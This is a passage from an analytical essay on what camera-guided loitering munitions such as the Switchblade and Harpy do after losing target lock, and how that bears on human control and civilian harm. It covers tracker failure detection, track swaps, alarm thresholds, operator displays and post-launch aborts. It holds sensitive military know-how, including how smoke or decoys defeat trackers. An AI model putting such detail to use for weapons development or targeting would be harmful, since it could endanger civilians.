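# What a guided munition does after it loses its target: abort, ask the operator, continue or search again

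## What the operator chooses and what loss of lock means

A guided munition is a weapon that corrects its own course after launch. Some fly to fixed coordinates, and others follow a laser spot that a soldier holds on the target. Many newer ones carry a camera and an onboard computer. An operator marks a vehicle or a building on a video screen, and the munition follows it on its own until it hits. Smoke, trees or a passing vehicle can block the camera's view of the target seconds before impact. Depending on its design, the munition may then turn away, ask the operator what to do, fly on without seeing the target or search for it again. Some of these responses can lead it to strike something the operator didn't choose.

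Most of these weapons are loitering munitions, small uncrewed aircraft that carry a warhead and destroy themselves in the attack. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) defines them by their ability to stay in the air for some time before striking, which lets the operator decide when and what to hit. The American Switchblade 300 weighs 5.5 pounds, fits in a backpack and flies for 15 minutes, according to Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine*; the larger Switchblade 600 flies for 40 minutes and carries a warhead that can defeat armour. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 models that at least 16 states had acquired.

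Writers disagree about how much these weapons do on their own. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* adopts the analyst Paul Scharre's definition of a loitering munition as a weapon that searches for, selects and attacks targets with no human able to intervene. Bode and Watts found that makers advertise most existing models as needing an operator to authorise each strike, but that public sources reveal little about how good that control is in practice. Writers disagree partly because there is no accepted benchmark for a fully autonomous weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes autonomy as a spectrum across several functions, such as sensing, identifying and engaging a target. Scharre's definition and the makers' description also fit different weapons. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, can hunt for air-defence radars without a human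 choosing a particular one, whereas a Switchblade operator chooses the specific target. The question of what happens after a munition loses its target is mostly about weapons like the Switchblade, because a person chose that target.

### One attack from launch to impact

The person who orders the launch of a loitering munition may not yet know what it will hit. Bode and Watts note that operators can launch many of these munitions without knowing when or where they will strike. At this stage a human has chosen an area and perhaps a broad type of target. The autopilot then flies the aircraft through points the operator plots on a map. The Polish Warmate also has a mode for circling a given area and another for a slow dive in which the operator picks a target.

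In the simplest case, the operator then spots a target by watching the video. Some models add automatic target recognition, software that compares the camera image with stored signatures of objects such as tanks and points out matches. Analysts cited by Bode and Watts call most of this software rather rudimentary. It can recognize large, distinctive objects but does worse in cluttered scenes, in bad weather and against decoys, so most users have a person check what it finds.

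The operator chooses the target by designating it, that is, by marking one object or place. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, US targeting doctrine still describes current practice in roughly these terms, with a human initiating actions. The April 2026 revision of the doctrine also envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them.

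After the operator designates a target, the munition acquires lock, meaning that its sensor follows the designated object and the onboard computer steers by the sensor's readings. Steve Gitlin of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, explained in 2020 that the operator only indicates what to look at and "the onboard computer flies the aircraft to that point and maintains on target". *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) compares such weapons to an arrow with stabilisers that return it to the path the archer set. On this account, the arrow still follows human intent even though no human controls it in flight. That seems right while the lock lasts. Once the lock fails, the munition needs another way to follow the operator's intent, and it is not obvious that one exists.

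As the munition dives at the target in the final approach, the operator can only veto the attack. Many models have a wave-off, a command that calls off an attack under way. When the US Army set requirements for a small loitering munition, the Lethal Miniature Aerial Munition System, it required that the weapon track targets autonomously in cluttered surroundings and that operators be able to wave it off in mid-flight. A fast munition needs time to turn, so there is a last abort point before impact, after which no command can keep it out of the impact area.

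### This object, this kind or this place

An operator who marks a truck on a screen may mean that particular truck, any truck of that model, or whatever is at that location. The difference doesn't affect what the munition hits while the truck is parked and alone, but it matters once the truck drives off or another one arrives.

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) clearly distinguishes particular targets from types of target. An operator can select an individual target or a specific group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a specific group. This matters legally and bureaucratically because the directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous only if it is intended to engage targets that an operator has selected.

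Designation by kind relies on a target profile, a pattern of sensor data that represents the intended target, and the munition attacks whatever matches it. Brookings compares anti-radar munitions of this type to airborne mines. By its figures, the Harpy can search for 2.5 hours and cover more than 300 miles, while the HARM, a homing missile that humans direct at a radar site, has about 4.5 minutes and 55 miles of flight. The US Air Force abandoned the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, a munition for hunting mobile missile launchers, in the early 2000s after judging the lack of human oversight too great a risk, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone.

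A weapon given only a target's coordinates doesn't need to recognize the target. But the coordinates are fixed and don't indicate what will be there when the weapon arrives. This hardly matters for a bridge or a bunker, but it matters a great deal for a vehicle, which can move away.

Lock lets a munition follow one individual object. The munition has an image patch that looks like a truck, a position and perhaps a speed, and only the unbroken track since the operator marked the truck identifies it as the target. After a break, the munition still has a description that other trucks may fit and a last known position that the truck may have left. If it continues by itself, its target becomes a type of object or a place instead of the individual object the operator chose. A very detailed description might narrow the type down to a single vehicle, but Bode and Watts point out that a target profile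 is always a technical approximation of what the user means to strike.

### The scene around the target

When the operator designated the truck, the video also showed who stood near it, which buildings were close and whether the road was empty, and the decision to attack depended on all of this. Bode and Watts write that the law requires humans to make certain judgements that depend on context, including whether an attack is proportionate and what precautions it needs. The lock follows the truck without making any of these judgements, so a child walking up to the truck does not affect the quality of the track.

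Popular Science says a Switchblade operator might call off an attack because a civilian walks into the area or because the supposed tank turns out, on a closer view, to be a school bus. Even a perfect lock would not prevent either mistake. The munition can be tracking the right object when the civilian arrives, and it would follow the wrongly designated bus through to impact. The Department of Defense's term "unintended engagement" covers both cases, since it includes force against people or objects that the operator did not intend as targets, as well as unacceptable collateral damage.

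Loss of lock puts less human judgement at risk if the operator did not look carefully at the target before approving it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes the argument that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve a machine's recommendations exercises little judgement, if any.

### Loss of lock and loss of link

Loss of lock means the munition can no longer find the designated object, or its software no longer rates the track as reliable. Loss of link means the radio or cable connection between operator and munition has failed. Either can happen without the other.

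Losing the link to the operator and losing the target affect human control quite differently. Radio jamming can cut off the operator while the camera keeps tracking the target, and a decoy can fool the tracker while the operator still has a clear video feed. The two are easy to confuse. The Department of Defense's definition of "failure", for instance, puts degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys in a single list.

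| | Link works | Link lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Lock held** | The munition steers itself at the designated object. The operator can watch and can wave it off until the last abort point. | The munition still steers at the designated object. Nobody can wave it off, and nobody sees a change in the scene. |
| **Lock lost** | The munition has nothing to steer by. The operator can still step in if there is time. | The munition has nothing to steer by and no one to ask. Only a fallback rule, an instruction fixed before the attack, settles what it does. |

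Losing both the lock and the link is the worst case for most purposes. A munition that keeps its lock after losing the link is also troubling, because it does exactly what the operator ordered and the operator can no longer cancel the order. When only the lock is lost, what can be done next depends on what the video shows. The operator may still recognise the truck after the tracker has dropped it, or may see only smoke.

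The table omits one failure, the track swap. In a track swap, the munition follows an object other than the designated one, such as a different truck, and reports no loss, so the operator's display still shows a healthy lock. Whether a munition can detect a swap, or detect an ordinary loss in time, depends on its tracking software.

### Four responses and three tests

A munition that has lost lock can respond in four ways. It can self-abort, breaking off the attack without an order. It can return the decision to the operator, who then designates a target again or calls off the attack. It can coast, flying on towards the target's last known or predicted position without seeing the target. Or it can re-search, looking for the target again within a search area (the ground or sea that its sensor may examine) and locking on without asking the operator. The US directive lists only termination and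 further operator input as remedies when a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the limits its operator intended.

Three questions help to compare these responses: whether the munition is attacking the object the operator designated, whether the circumstances the operator judged still hold, and whether a human can still stop the attack. An attack can meet one of these conditions and fail another. If a munition finds the right truck again after a bus has parked beside it, the target is the same but the circumstances have changed. If it dives at the wrong truck on an empty road, it may harm no bystander, but nobody decided that this truck was a lawful target.

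The question about stopping the attack differs from the others because a good answer to it can make up for bad answers to the rest. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* distinguishes control by design, which people exercise before the attack, from control by terminating an engagement under way. A fallback rule is a form of control by design. A wave-off is a form of termination, and it can stop an attack on the wrong truck if the link works and the munition has not passed its last abort point. Someone must also be watching, since according to Popular Science the ability to "un-fire" a missile is useful only if a human is able and willing to watch the video until it ends.

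### An invented example: one truck among four

This fictional case uses round figures that describe no real weapon. An operator designates one military truck. Nearby are three similar trucks that the operator has not assessed, which could be military or civilian, empty or full of people. The munition approaches at 30 metres per second and loses lock 300 metres from the target, 10 seconds before impact. The truck can move at up to 10 metres per second, and the munition needs 3 seconds to turn away. The radio link works unless stated otherwise.

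The last abort point therefore comes 7 seconds after loss of lock, when the munition is 90 metres from impact. The operator has less time than that to intervene, because the alert has to reach the screen, the operator has to make sense of the picture, and the command has to travel back.

The truck can be up to 70 metres from its last known position at the last abort point and up to 100 metres from it at impact. A circle with a radius of 100 metres covers a little over three hectares, or about four football pitches. If the other trucks are equally fast, any of them that was within 100 metres of the last known position can be at that position when the munition arrives.

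People also move during the 10 seconds. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres, enough to get from a doorway to the side of the truck. An operator who is still watching may see this in time to wave the munition off. If the operator looked away after designation, their judgement about who stood near the truck is, at impact, 10 seconds old plus the time the munition had flown under lock.

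## How a munition detects that its track has failed

All four responses begin only when the munition's software declares the target lost. If it never does, the munition flies on as if it still had a lock, whichever response its designers chose. If the software declares a loss too readily, it interrupts attacks that were going well.

### What a tracker reports

A tracker is the software that finds the target in each new video frame. It usually produces a match score, which measures how closely the best candidate in the frame resembles the stored picture of the target. It may also predict the target's position from its recent motion. Some trackers separately judge whether the target is in view.

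The simplest way to turn these outputs into a decision is a yes-or-no flag. Raytheon's patent *Recapture of remotely-tracked command guided vehicle into the tracker's field-of-view* describes such a flag for the TOW, a wire-guided anti-tank missile. The TOW's tracker follows the missile rather than the target, but the logic is the same. The launcher sends new steering commands while the "track valid" flag is true. When the flag turns false, the launcher holds the last valid command until the track returns or an abort command comes.

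A finer scheme has three states: tracking, degraded and lost. In the degraded state the score has dropped or become erratic, and the munition keeps steering by the track while the software waits for more evidence. Waiting makes sense because motion blur or a passing lamppost can spoil a few frames of a good track. *STORM* (2025), a research system for tracking objects, smooths its score over time and declares a loss only when the smoothed score stays past a threshold for several consecutive frames. But the munition keeps flying during the wait. In the invented example of the four trucks, it has 210 metres between losing lock and its last abort point, and it covers 30 metres every second.

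### Reported losses and track swaps

Smoke or a building can hide the truck, or the truck can pass out of the frame. In either case the score falls because nothing in the frame looks much like the truck, and the software reports a loss, though it may get the reason wrong. According to *Tracking the Unseen* (2026), most trackers cannot work out where a hidden target is and often treat it as having left the scene. This error matters because a truck behind a wall and a truck that has driven away call for different decisions.

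A munition does not detect a track swap, in which its tracker moves from the target to a similar object. Suppose the designated truck passes behind another of the same model, and the tracker picks the wrong one when they separate. The tracker's score measures resemblance to a stored picture of the truck, so the wrong truck also scores well. Many trackers also update their memory of the target as they go, so they may soon be comparing the wrong truck with pictures of itself. *When Trackers Fail* (Bundele, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in SAM3, a recent general-purpose model that can track objects in video. A wrong prediction enters SAM3's memory and affects later predictions, and the model has no explicit way to recognise that it has failed.

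A munition can respond to a failed track only if it detects the failure. If its tracker swaps to the wrong truck undetected, the munition will hit that truck even if it has a very strict self-abort rule, because nothing triggers the rule. A stricter threshold helps only if the swap disturbs the confidence score. Some swaps do, and Bundele and colleagues use an unstable score as one of their warning signs, but a clean swap between two similar trucks may leave the score steady.

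### Where to set the alarm

Some invented numbers show what is at stake in choosing a threshold. Suppose the track goes wrong in 5% of runs. The alarm catches 90% of those and also sounds in 10% of the good runs. Out of 1,000 runs:

| | Alarm sounds | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Track wrong** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Track good** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms (32%) are real. The other 95 interrupt good attacks (9.5% of all runs), and 5 wrong tracks (0.5%) go unnoticed. Most alarms are false even though the alarm is fairly accurate, because good runs outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1. In a harder scene, where the track goes wrong in 20% of runs, the same alarm would be right 69% of the times it sounded, but it would miss four times as many wrong tracks.

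The designer can make the alarm more sensitive. Say it now catches 98% of wrong tracks but sounds in 30% of good runs. Unnoticed wrong tracks fall from 5 to 1, and interrupted good attacks rise from 95 to 285. Whether that is a good trade depends on the response that follows:

- If the munition aborts by itself, each false alarm costs an attack.
- If it asks the operator, a false alarm costs a few seconds of attention, provided there are seconds to spare.
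- If it coasts, it gives up good steering for a guess.
- If it searches again, it lets go of the right truck and may lock on to another, so the false alarm can itself cause a wrong strike.

A threshold suited to a munition that asks its operator could therefore be a bad one for a munition that searches again on its own.

These calculations also overstate the alarm's value, because they assume that greater sensitivity will catch most of the remaining wrong tracks. If those tracks are clean swaps, raising the sensitivity will add false alarms but catch few more wrong tracks.

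### How well trackers notice that the target has gone

Most of the open evidence comes from civilian computer vision, where researchers mark an object's true position in each frame of a video and compare the tracker's output with it. *HQ-SMem* (2025) lists results from VOTS2024, an annual tracking competition, broken down by type of mistake. The table shows the results for six of the trackers.

| Tracker | Correctly reports that the target is absent | Wrongly reports that the target is absent | Drifts off the target |
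|---|---|---|---|
| tapall_ai | 89% | 25% | 4% |
| Cutie-SAM | 85% | 21% | 6% |
| S3_Track | 78% | 7% | 4% |
| AOT | 47% | 10% | 14% |
| oswinb_dm_deaot | 1% | 1% | 14% |
| goten | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The bottom two trackers almost never report that a target has gone, and they spend much of their time tracking something else. The top tracker detects most absences, but it also wrongly reports the target missing in a quarter of frames. S3_Track did well on all three measures, so a better tracker can reduce the trade-off, but it still failed to report about a fifth of absences.

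Trackers score much worse in crowded scenes. In the MOSEv2 dataset, 61.8% of targets disappear at some point and each has on average 13.6 similar objects around it, according to *Pseudo-Label Enhanced Cascaded Framework* (2025). *MOSEv2* (2025), which introduced the dataset, tested conventional trackers on it and found that they scored between 23.3% and 27.8% on a standard measure of how well the predicted box overlaps the true one, far below their results on other datasets. Progress against drift looks gradual. *Drift-Resilient Temporal Priors for Visual Tracking* (2026) reduced the drift rate from 10% to 8% on DiDi, a dataset with many look-alike objects.

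Another approach is to add a second program that checks the first. Bundele and colleagues had a vision-language model, which can reason about images, look at earlier frames and judge whether SAM3 was still on the right object. They tested it on SecVOS, a set of 160 videos with many scene changes. In 502 checks where the target was in view, 76.8% of the checker's alarms were correct, and it caught 60% of the wrong tracks. The first figure looks far better than the 32% in the invented example, but the checker ran only at moments that already looked suspicious. Its published accuracy figures imply that SAM3 was wrong in about 54% of those checks. If the checker kept the same error rates in a setting where only 5% of tracks were wrong, about 13% of its alarms would be real. (Its error rates would probably improve on easier frames, so this is a pessimistic estimate.)

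The system skips the check whenever SAM3's confidence is high, which saves time but misses cases where SAM3 has switched to the wrong object with high confidence. Of the system's 88 corrections, 17 (about one in five) replaced a correct track, nearly always with a wrong one. In a munition, this kind of false alarm would cause a wrong lock.

*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) proposes a more statistically rigorous alarm. The method keeps a running measure of evidence that the track has failed, which grows while tracking quality stays below a chosen level. The alarm sounds when the measure passes a limit derived from the acceptable rate of false alarms. In tests with two older trackers on 50 videos from each of four datasets, false alarms stayed under the 10% target throughout. Average delays ranged from 21 to 178 frames,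 or about 0.9 to 5.9 seconds at the datasets' frame rates. In the example of the four trucks, a delay of 5.9 seconds would leave about one second before the last abort point.

However, Monroy Muñoz and colleagues obtained these results by giving the method the target's true position in each frame, which a munition in flight does not have. Without it, the method must rely on the tracker's own scores, and a tracker that has locked on to another object can appear to have recovered. In one video of a sheep, the simplest score stayed high after the tracker had drifted off and never triggered an alarm, though two other scores eventually did. The researchers say the method still needs testing on target switches and camouflage, the cases that matter most for a munition.

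### From benchmark videos to a closing munition

There are several reasons to doubt that these figures apply to a munition diving at a truck. One is that the camera is moving towards the target. Between 300 and 90 metres, the truck's width in the picture more than triples and its area grows elevenfold within 7 seconds. The tracker has to keep updating its stored picture of the truck to match, and an update can add the wrong object to its memory.

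A low-cost camera adds noise, blur and poor contrast, and a threshold that works on clean images may not work on these. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies of this problem in object detectors, which find objects in single images. In one, researchers set thresholds on one collection of driving images and tested them on another, and the detector's main error was missing objects. In the other, recalibration made the confidence scores more trustworthy in fog, but the detector still located objects less well. Neither method guarantees a miss rate once conditions change. A maker who uses clear test flights to set the threshold for a track-failure alarm has much the same problem when the munition flies over a smoky road.

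Computing power also limits the choice of tracker. Bundele and colleagues' full system took 71.8 seconds per video on an H100, a data-centre processor, compared with 12.2 seconds for SAM3 alone, and they say it does not run in real time. A small munition has far less computing power, so its tracker may be closer to the older, lighter ones that Monroy Muñoz and colleagues tested. *The Third Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2025 Challenge Results* (Kristan, Matas and colleagues, 2025) describes a new sub-challenge that scores trackers under real-time limits.

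The benchmarks also count frames, so they don't show how often a munition's single strike would hit the wrong object. A drift rate of 4% could mean that a tracker briefly loses the target in every video and recovers, or that it ends up on the wrong object in one video out of 25. Only the second would usually lead to a wrong strike. Benchmark videos also don't usually include an enemy who sets out decoys, though the Department of Defense requires testing against adversaries who take realistic countermeasures.

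A munition's task is easier than these benchmarks in some ways. SecVOS contains cuts between camera shots, which a munition's video does not, and a maker interested only in vehicles can train its tracker on them. *Tracking the Unseen* uses a purpose-made military dataset that simulates battlefield occlusion, so some open work is closer to the real task. These percentages make it hard to assume that a munition will reliably detect when it has lost its target, but none of them can be treated as a failure rate for weapons.

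### What the operator's screen shows

The operator may be the only remaining check on a track swap, but can catch one only if the screen shows more than the tracker's output. The Department of Defense directive requires the interface to "provide transparent feedback on system status" and to indicate clearly which actions fall to the operator and which to the system. It does not specify what the interface must show about a track.

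Trackers commonly show their result as a box around the target. The software can draw the same box whether the camera sees a truck now or sees only smoke where the software predicts the truck to be. The box also doesn't show similar objects that the tracker could mistake for the target. SAM2, the predecessor of SAM3, produces three candidate outlines in each frame and keeps one. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) found that in the frames before a failure, the look-alike object already appeared among the discarded outlines, a warning that a screen with a single box would not show.

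Adding the match score as a percentage could make matters worse, because an operator would naturally read "90%" as a nine-in-ten chance that this is the right truck. That reading is correct only if the score is well calibrated, meaning that tracks scored 90% are right nine times in ten. *Uncertainty-Guided Inference-Time Depth Adaptation for Transformer-Based Visual Tracking* (2026) found that some confidence measures follow tracking accuracy closely but are still poorly calibrated. Even a well-calibrated score is accurate only on average across many scenes, and it may be badly wrong in one with three similar trucks.

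A more useful screen would change the box's appearance as the track's status changes from tracking to degraded to lost. It would draw predicted positions differently from observed ones, surround the predicted position with an area that grows as the prediction ages, and mark any other object that matches almost as well. It would also show what the munition will do if nobody acts and how long remains until the last abort point. The display has to be readable at a glance because the operator may have only seconds to react.

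If the tracker may have switched from one truck to another, the most useful addition to the operator's live view is probably a picture of the target from the moment of designation. The operator might then notice a different load or a missing canopy that the tracker's score doesn't register. If the two trucks look identical, the picture won't help, and the operator would need to have watched them cross or to see a replay. All of this requires a working link to the munition.

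## Breaking off the attack automatically

A munition that aborts on its own doesn't need an operator watching a screen, or even a radio link. It breaks off the attack when its software declares the lock on the target lost. It is then still in the air with an explosive warhead, so its designers also have to decide where it goes next and what happens to the explosive.

### After the munition turns away

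The simplest option is to go back to circling. Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting munition, dives at the source of a radar signal but abandons the dive and resumes circling if the radar stops transmitting. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), written with help from the maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), describes this abort as automatic. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, trace the same claim to IAI's website and cite media reports that Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, a very similar weapon, does the same. Officials at Chien Hsiang's developer say it can fly more than 500 kilometres while it waits for the radar to come back on.

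Whether circling ends the attack depends on what the munition does when a target reappears. Harpy attacks any radar that matches its stored signatures, without operator approval. After aborting a dive, it starts a new search. If an operator chose one particular truck, circling preserves that choice only if the munition then waits for a new designation.

A munition can also fly to a disposal area, a patch of ground or water chosen in advance for it to crash in. The newer Harpy NG can ditch in such an area if it can't find its target, according to an Israeli press report that Watts and Bode cite. Its users can instead program it to attack a secondary target, which isn't an abort. The Taurus, a German-Swedish cruise missile, reportedly steers to a preset crash point if its camera image doesn't match the stored model of the target, but that claim is poorly documented.

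Self-destruction has the weakest evidence of the options. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2017) reports that early loitering munitions destroyed themselves if they found no target, but doesn't say which models did. Weapons Parade, an enthusiast website, attributes a self-destruct function to Harpy. The maker's brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), doesn't mention one, but this is weak evidence against it because the brochure also omits the automatic abort.

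The remaining options depend on the fuze, the device that sets off the warhead. Rogue 1, a small munition made by the American company Teledyne FLIR, has a mechanical fuze that the operator can disarm during or after flight, a company official told Shephard (*Teledyne FLIR white paper provides guidance on reusable loitering munitions*, 2025). After landing, a visual indicator shows when the munition is safe to approach. The official added that other companies were very interested in how Teledyne FLIR had persuaded safety boards to allow this, which suggests that certification is a serious obstacle.

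Some munitions can return if their fuze is safe. According to The Aviationist, IAI's small quadcopter Rotem can return to its operator for reloading and reuse. The Israeli SkyStriker can land with a parachute and an airbag, StrategyPage reports, and the maker of the Hero-120 says it can fly to a recovery area after an abort. Harpy and the related camera-guided Harop have no landing gear or parachute, which The Aviationist explains would have made them heavier, more complex and more expensive.

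Nearly all of these claims come from makers, directly or through the trade press. Watts and Bode say they have not used these weapons or seen them tested, and cannot know which features armies have fielded. A bigger problem for the truck example is that the well-documented automatic aborts belong to anti-radar weapons, which have an easy cue because the radar signal stops. For camera-guided munitions, makers mostly describe an abort that the operator orders. IAI's *HAROP* (2025), for instance, says a remote human supervises the weapon and can abort its attack. These munitions show that a small aircraft can turn away from a target, circle and sometimes land, but not that it will do so by itself when it loses sight of a truck.

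### The last 90 metres

In the example of the four trucks, the last abort point comes 3 seconds, or 90 metres, before impact. The munition loses lock at 300 metres, so the software has 7 seconds to declare the loss. If smoke had covered the truck when the munition was 150 metres away, the software would have had 2 seconds, and at 90 metres or less it would have had no time.

A self-aborting munition therefore needs a second rule for a loss of lock in the last 3 seconds. By then it can't turn away, so it will land near the truck's last known position, and the truck can have moved at most 30 metres. The rule can only determine whether the warhead detonates. Disarming it would protect people nearby from the blast, though a munition that lands at 108 kilometres per hour can still kill someone. Teledyne FLIR claims that Rogue 1 can be disarmed in flight but doesn't specify how late.

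Makers usually give the last abort point in seconds, which can mislead because its distance from the target also depends on the munition's speed. Watts and Bode cite a press release from Elbit Systems, SkyStriker's maker, that says an operator can abort a strike up to 2 seconds before impact. At its top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, SkyStriker covers about 103 metres in that time, so its last abort point is farther from the target than the one in the example, which is 3 seconds before impact.

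### The precedent of guided bombs

Air crews already steer some weapons away from their targets after release. American crews call this a "shift cold", and the official term is post-launch abort. Just Security's *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic and International Humanitarian Law* explains that it works mainly with laser-guided weapons, because someone can redirect them in flight. A bomb that steers by satellite to coordinates fixed before release usually can't change course this way.

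On 9 September 2015, an uncrewed coalition aircraft attacked an Islamic State checkpoint near Shaddadi, Syria, according to a US Department of Defense account in the BBC's *How "shift cold" works*. After the aircraft had released its weapon, a motorcycle carrying civilians approached the checkpoint, and the crew guided the weapon into an empty field nearby. The account isn't independent evidence, because the military is describing its own conduct, but unlike the brochures, it describes a specific diversion in combat.

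The Shaddadi crew chose the field after release. According to Just Security, planners can also pick empty spots beforehand if they have the time and intelligence, but they often have neither when a target appears suddenly. The US military's manual on close air support calls post-launch abort "a procedure of last resort" and warns against presenting it to decision makers as a way to reduce collateral damage.

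Just Security attributes this caution to the unpredictable results and the very short time available. A weapon's flight may last less than 30 seconds or a little over a minute. Within that time, someone has to notice the problem, weigh the value of the target and judge what the weapon might hit instead. The weapon then has to travel far enough from the civilians to reduce the harm to them, a distance that depends on its warhead. A 2,000-pound bomb must land much farther away than a Hellfire missile, whose warhead often weighs less than 20 pounds.

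A self-aborting munition avoids the delay of a human decision. It may also have an engine and some battery left, so it can reach a disposal area that a falling bomb could not. But no crew is watching the alternative impact point. The crew at Shaddadi could see that the field was empty, whereas a preset disposal area is only known to have been empty when someone last checked it. That may be good enough for open sea, but farmland near a village could fill with people within an hour. If civilians have moved into the disposal area, a munition with a single set of disposal coordinates will still fly there, while a crew could look for another spot.

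### Where an aborted munition comes down

A munition that aborts its attack and explodes in a dry disposal area could start a brush fire, even if nobody is there. An earlier instalment of StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2009) describes a US Navy jet that dropped a 500-pound bomb about 1,500 metres outside a practice range in Florida. The bomb landed in an uninhabited area and started a brush fire that burned 257 acres and cost $342,946 to deal with. The cause was a mistake at release, not an abort.

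A munition that self-destructs leaves less explosive for someone to find later, but its fragments can hit people below. Disarming it instead avoids the blast but leaves a warhead on the ground. A farmer who finds the wreck cannot tell whether the fuze worked as intended unless the munition has an indicator like the one on Rogue 1 and the farmer knows what it means. If the munition returns to its operator, a faulty fuze endangers the operator's own unit.

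Circling doesn't remove this problem either. According to European Security & Defence, a loitering munition can typically keep circling after an operator aborts its attack, until someone needs it or its power runs out. If it has no instruction by then about where to land or crash, the abort has only delayed the problem, and where the warhead comes down may depend on where the battery runs out.

### What self-abort protects

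A self-aborting munition that detects it has lost its target doesn't attack anything, provided it still has room to turn away. In the example, it won't hit one of the three unassessed trucks instead of the one the operator chose, even if jamming has cut the link. This is the main argument for the design, and a good one. Self-abort is also one of the two remedies the US directive lists.

Self-abort therefore does well on the three tests. The munition doesn't attack an object that the operator did not designate, it doesn't rely on an old judgement about who is standing nearby, and it stops the attack without anyone having to intervene. If the link is down, however, nobody can redirect the munition away from a disposal area that is no longer empty. Circling passes the tests only if a person must decide on any new attack, which Harpy doesn't require.

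None of this helps after an undetected track swap, or when the track is good but the scene around the target has changed. At Shaddadi, the civilians were safe because a crew was watching when the motorcycle arrived. The checkpoint was still there, so a munition with a good lock on it would not have turned away on its own.

### What it costs

Lost munitions are the easiest cost to estimate. In the previous section's invented figures, false alarms end 95 of every 1,000 attacks at the first alarm setting and 285 at the more sensitive one. European Security & Defence reports that Teledyne FLIR signed a $12 million contract with the US Marine Corps in April 2024 for 127 small loitering munitions, or about $94,000 each if the contract covered nothing else. At that price, if every munition were lost, the needless aborts would cost about $9 million at the first setting and about $27 million at the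 more sensitive one.

Recovering the munition or letting it try again would reduce these losses. Teledyne FLIR argues this in the white paper that Shephard describes, though it has an interest in selling recoverable munitions. A second attempt depends on how long the munition can fly. Harop can stay in the air for nine hours, so an abort may use up only a few minutes of its flight time. Watts and Bode put the Switchblade 300's total flight time at only 10 minutes, while Popular Science gives 15, and it may have used most of that before it reaches the target.

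The target may also escape. In September 2009 a British Harrier pilot was guiding a bomb towards a vehicle carrying a Taliban leader when the vehicle stopped near civilians, according to StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2009). Following rules of engagement that put civilians first, the pilot steered the bomb into a field, where it injured nobody. The vehicle sped off, and it took several days to find the leader again and kill him with another bomb. A munition that aborts automatically gives up the target whether the road is crowded or empty, without anyone considering what is at stake. In the truck example, if the munition needs a minute to come round and try again, the truck can be 600 metres away.

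For soldiers under fire, a delay of that length could be fatal. The Aviationist presents Rotem as an immediate response to ambushes and sniper attacks. If a munition aborts because dust has hidden the gunman, the squad that launched it stays exposed until it can try again. A wrong strike close to friendly troops could be worse than no strike, but an automatic rule can't distinguish between these situations.

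The enemy's response is harder to estimate. Once truck crews learn that a few seconds of smoke will make the munition leave, smoke becomes an easy defence that they can use again on the next pass. This is less of a problem for an anti-radar weapon, because a radar that switches off to survive also stops detecting aircraft. The Aviationist describes keeping air defences suppressed for hours as part of Harpy's role. A truck that drives under trees, by contrast, can still deliver its cargo. The automatic abort may therefore suit Harpy but work badly against vehicles.

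Designers can set the munition to abort only if the target stays hidden for some time, so that a brief obstruction doesn't end the attack, but in the truck example it can wait for 7 seconds at most.

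## Returning the decision to the operator

An operator can sometimes follow a target through smoke that defeats the tracker. An operator who saw a truck drive behind a barn can expect it to come out on the other side, and may recognise it by a torn canopy that the software ignores. Returning the decision to the operator can therefore save an attack that an automatic abort would have ended, and it lets the operator check again who is standing near the truck. This works only if the link is up, someone is watching and there is time to answer.

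### From the alert to a new order

When the software declares the target lost, the munition sends an alert to the operator's screen. If the munition flies on towards the truck's last known position while it waits for a reply, the operator must answer before the last abort point. If it turns away and circles, the operator has longer to answer, but the truck also has longer to move. In the example of the four trucks, a minute of circling enlarges the area the operator has to search from three hectares to about 113.

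An operator who can see the truck may designate it again, and the munition resumes the attack. Otherwise, the operator can wave the munition off, then either order a new attack later or send it away for good.

A new designation needs more time than a wave-off, because the munition also has to steer to wherever the truck has gone. At the last abort point, the munition is 90 metres from the truck's old position, and the truck could be 70 metres to one side of that position. A small aircraft at full speed may not be able to turn that sharply and still hit a moving vehicle. An operator who finds the truck late will often do better to wave the munition off and recommit it.

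### Wave-off and recommit on the Switchblade

The Switchblade has both functions, though most of what is public about them comes from its maker, AeroVironment. When it announced the Switchblade 600 in 2020, the company claimed that the operator has to confirm the target in an arming sequence before the munition can attack. It said the operator can then cancel the attack "within seconds of impact" if civilians are nearby, and send the same munition against the same target or a different one, several times if necessary. The company also said that operators can abort "at any time". That can't be literally true, because the aircraft needs time to turn, and the company doesn't say how many seconds before impact the option ends.

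The trade magazine Seapower repeated these claims without testing them. A US military account, Air University's *Army's 1st Cavalry Division Conducts First Switchblade 600 Live-Fire Exercise*, also says operators can wave off a strike in mid-flight if conditions change. Popular Science comes closest to describing a lost target. It reports that the people directing a Switchblade can call it off and recover it if they see that it no longer has a target.

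In all these accounts, the operator notices the problem and gives the order. AeroVironment's announcement doesn't mention what the munition does if its tracker loses the target or if the operator fails to respond. The Switchblade is therefore good evidence that an operator can call off an attack and start another, but not that the munition will ask for a decision.

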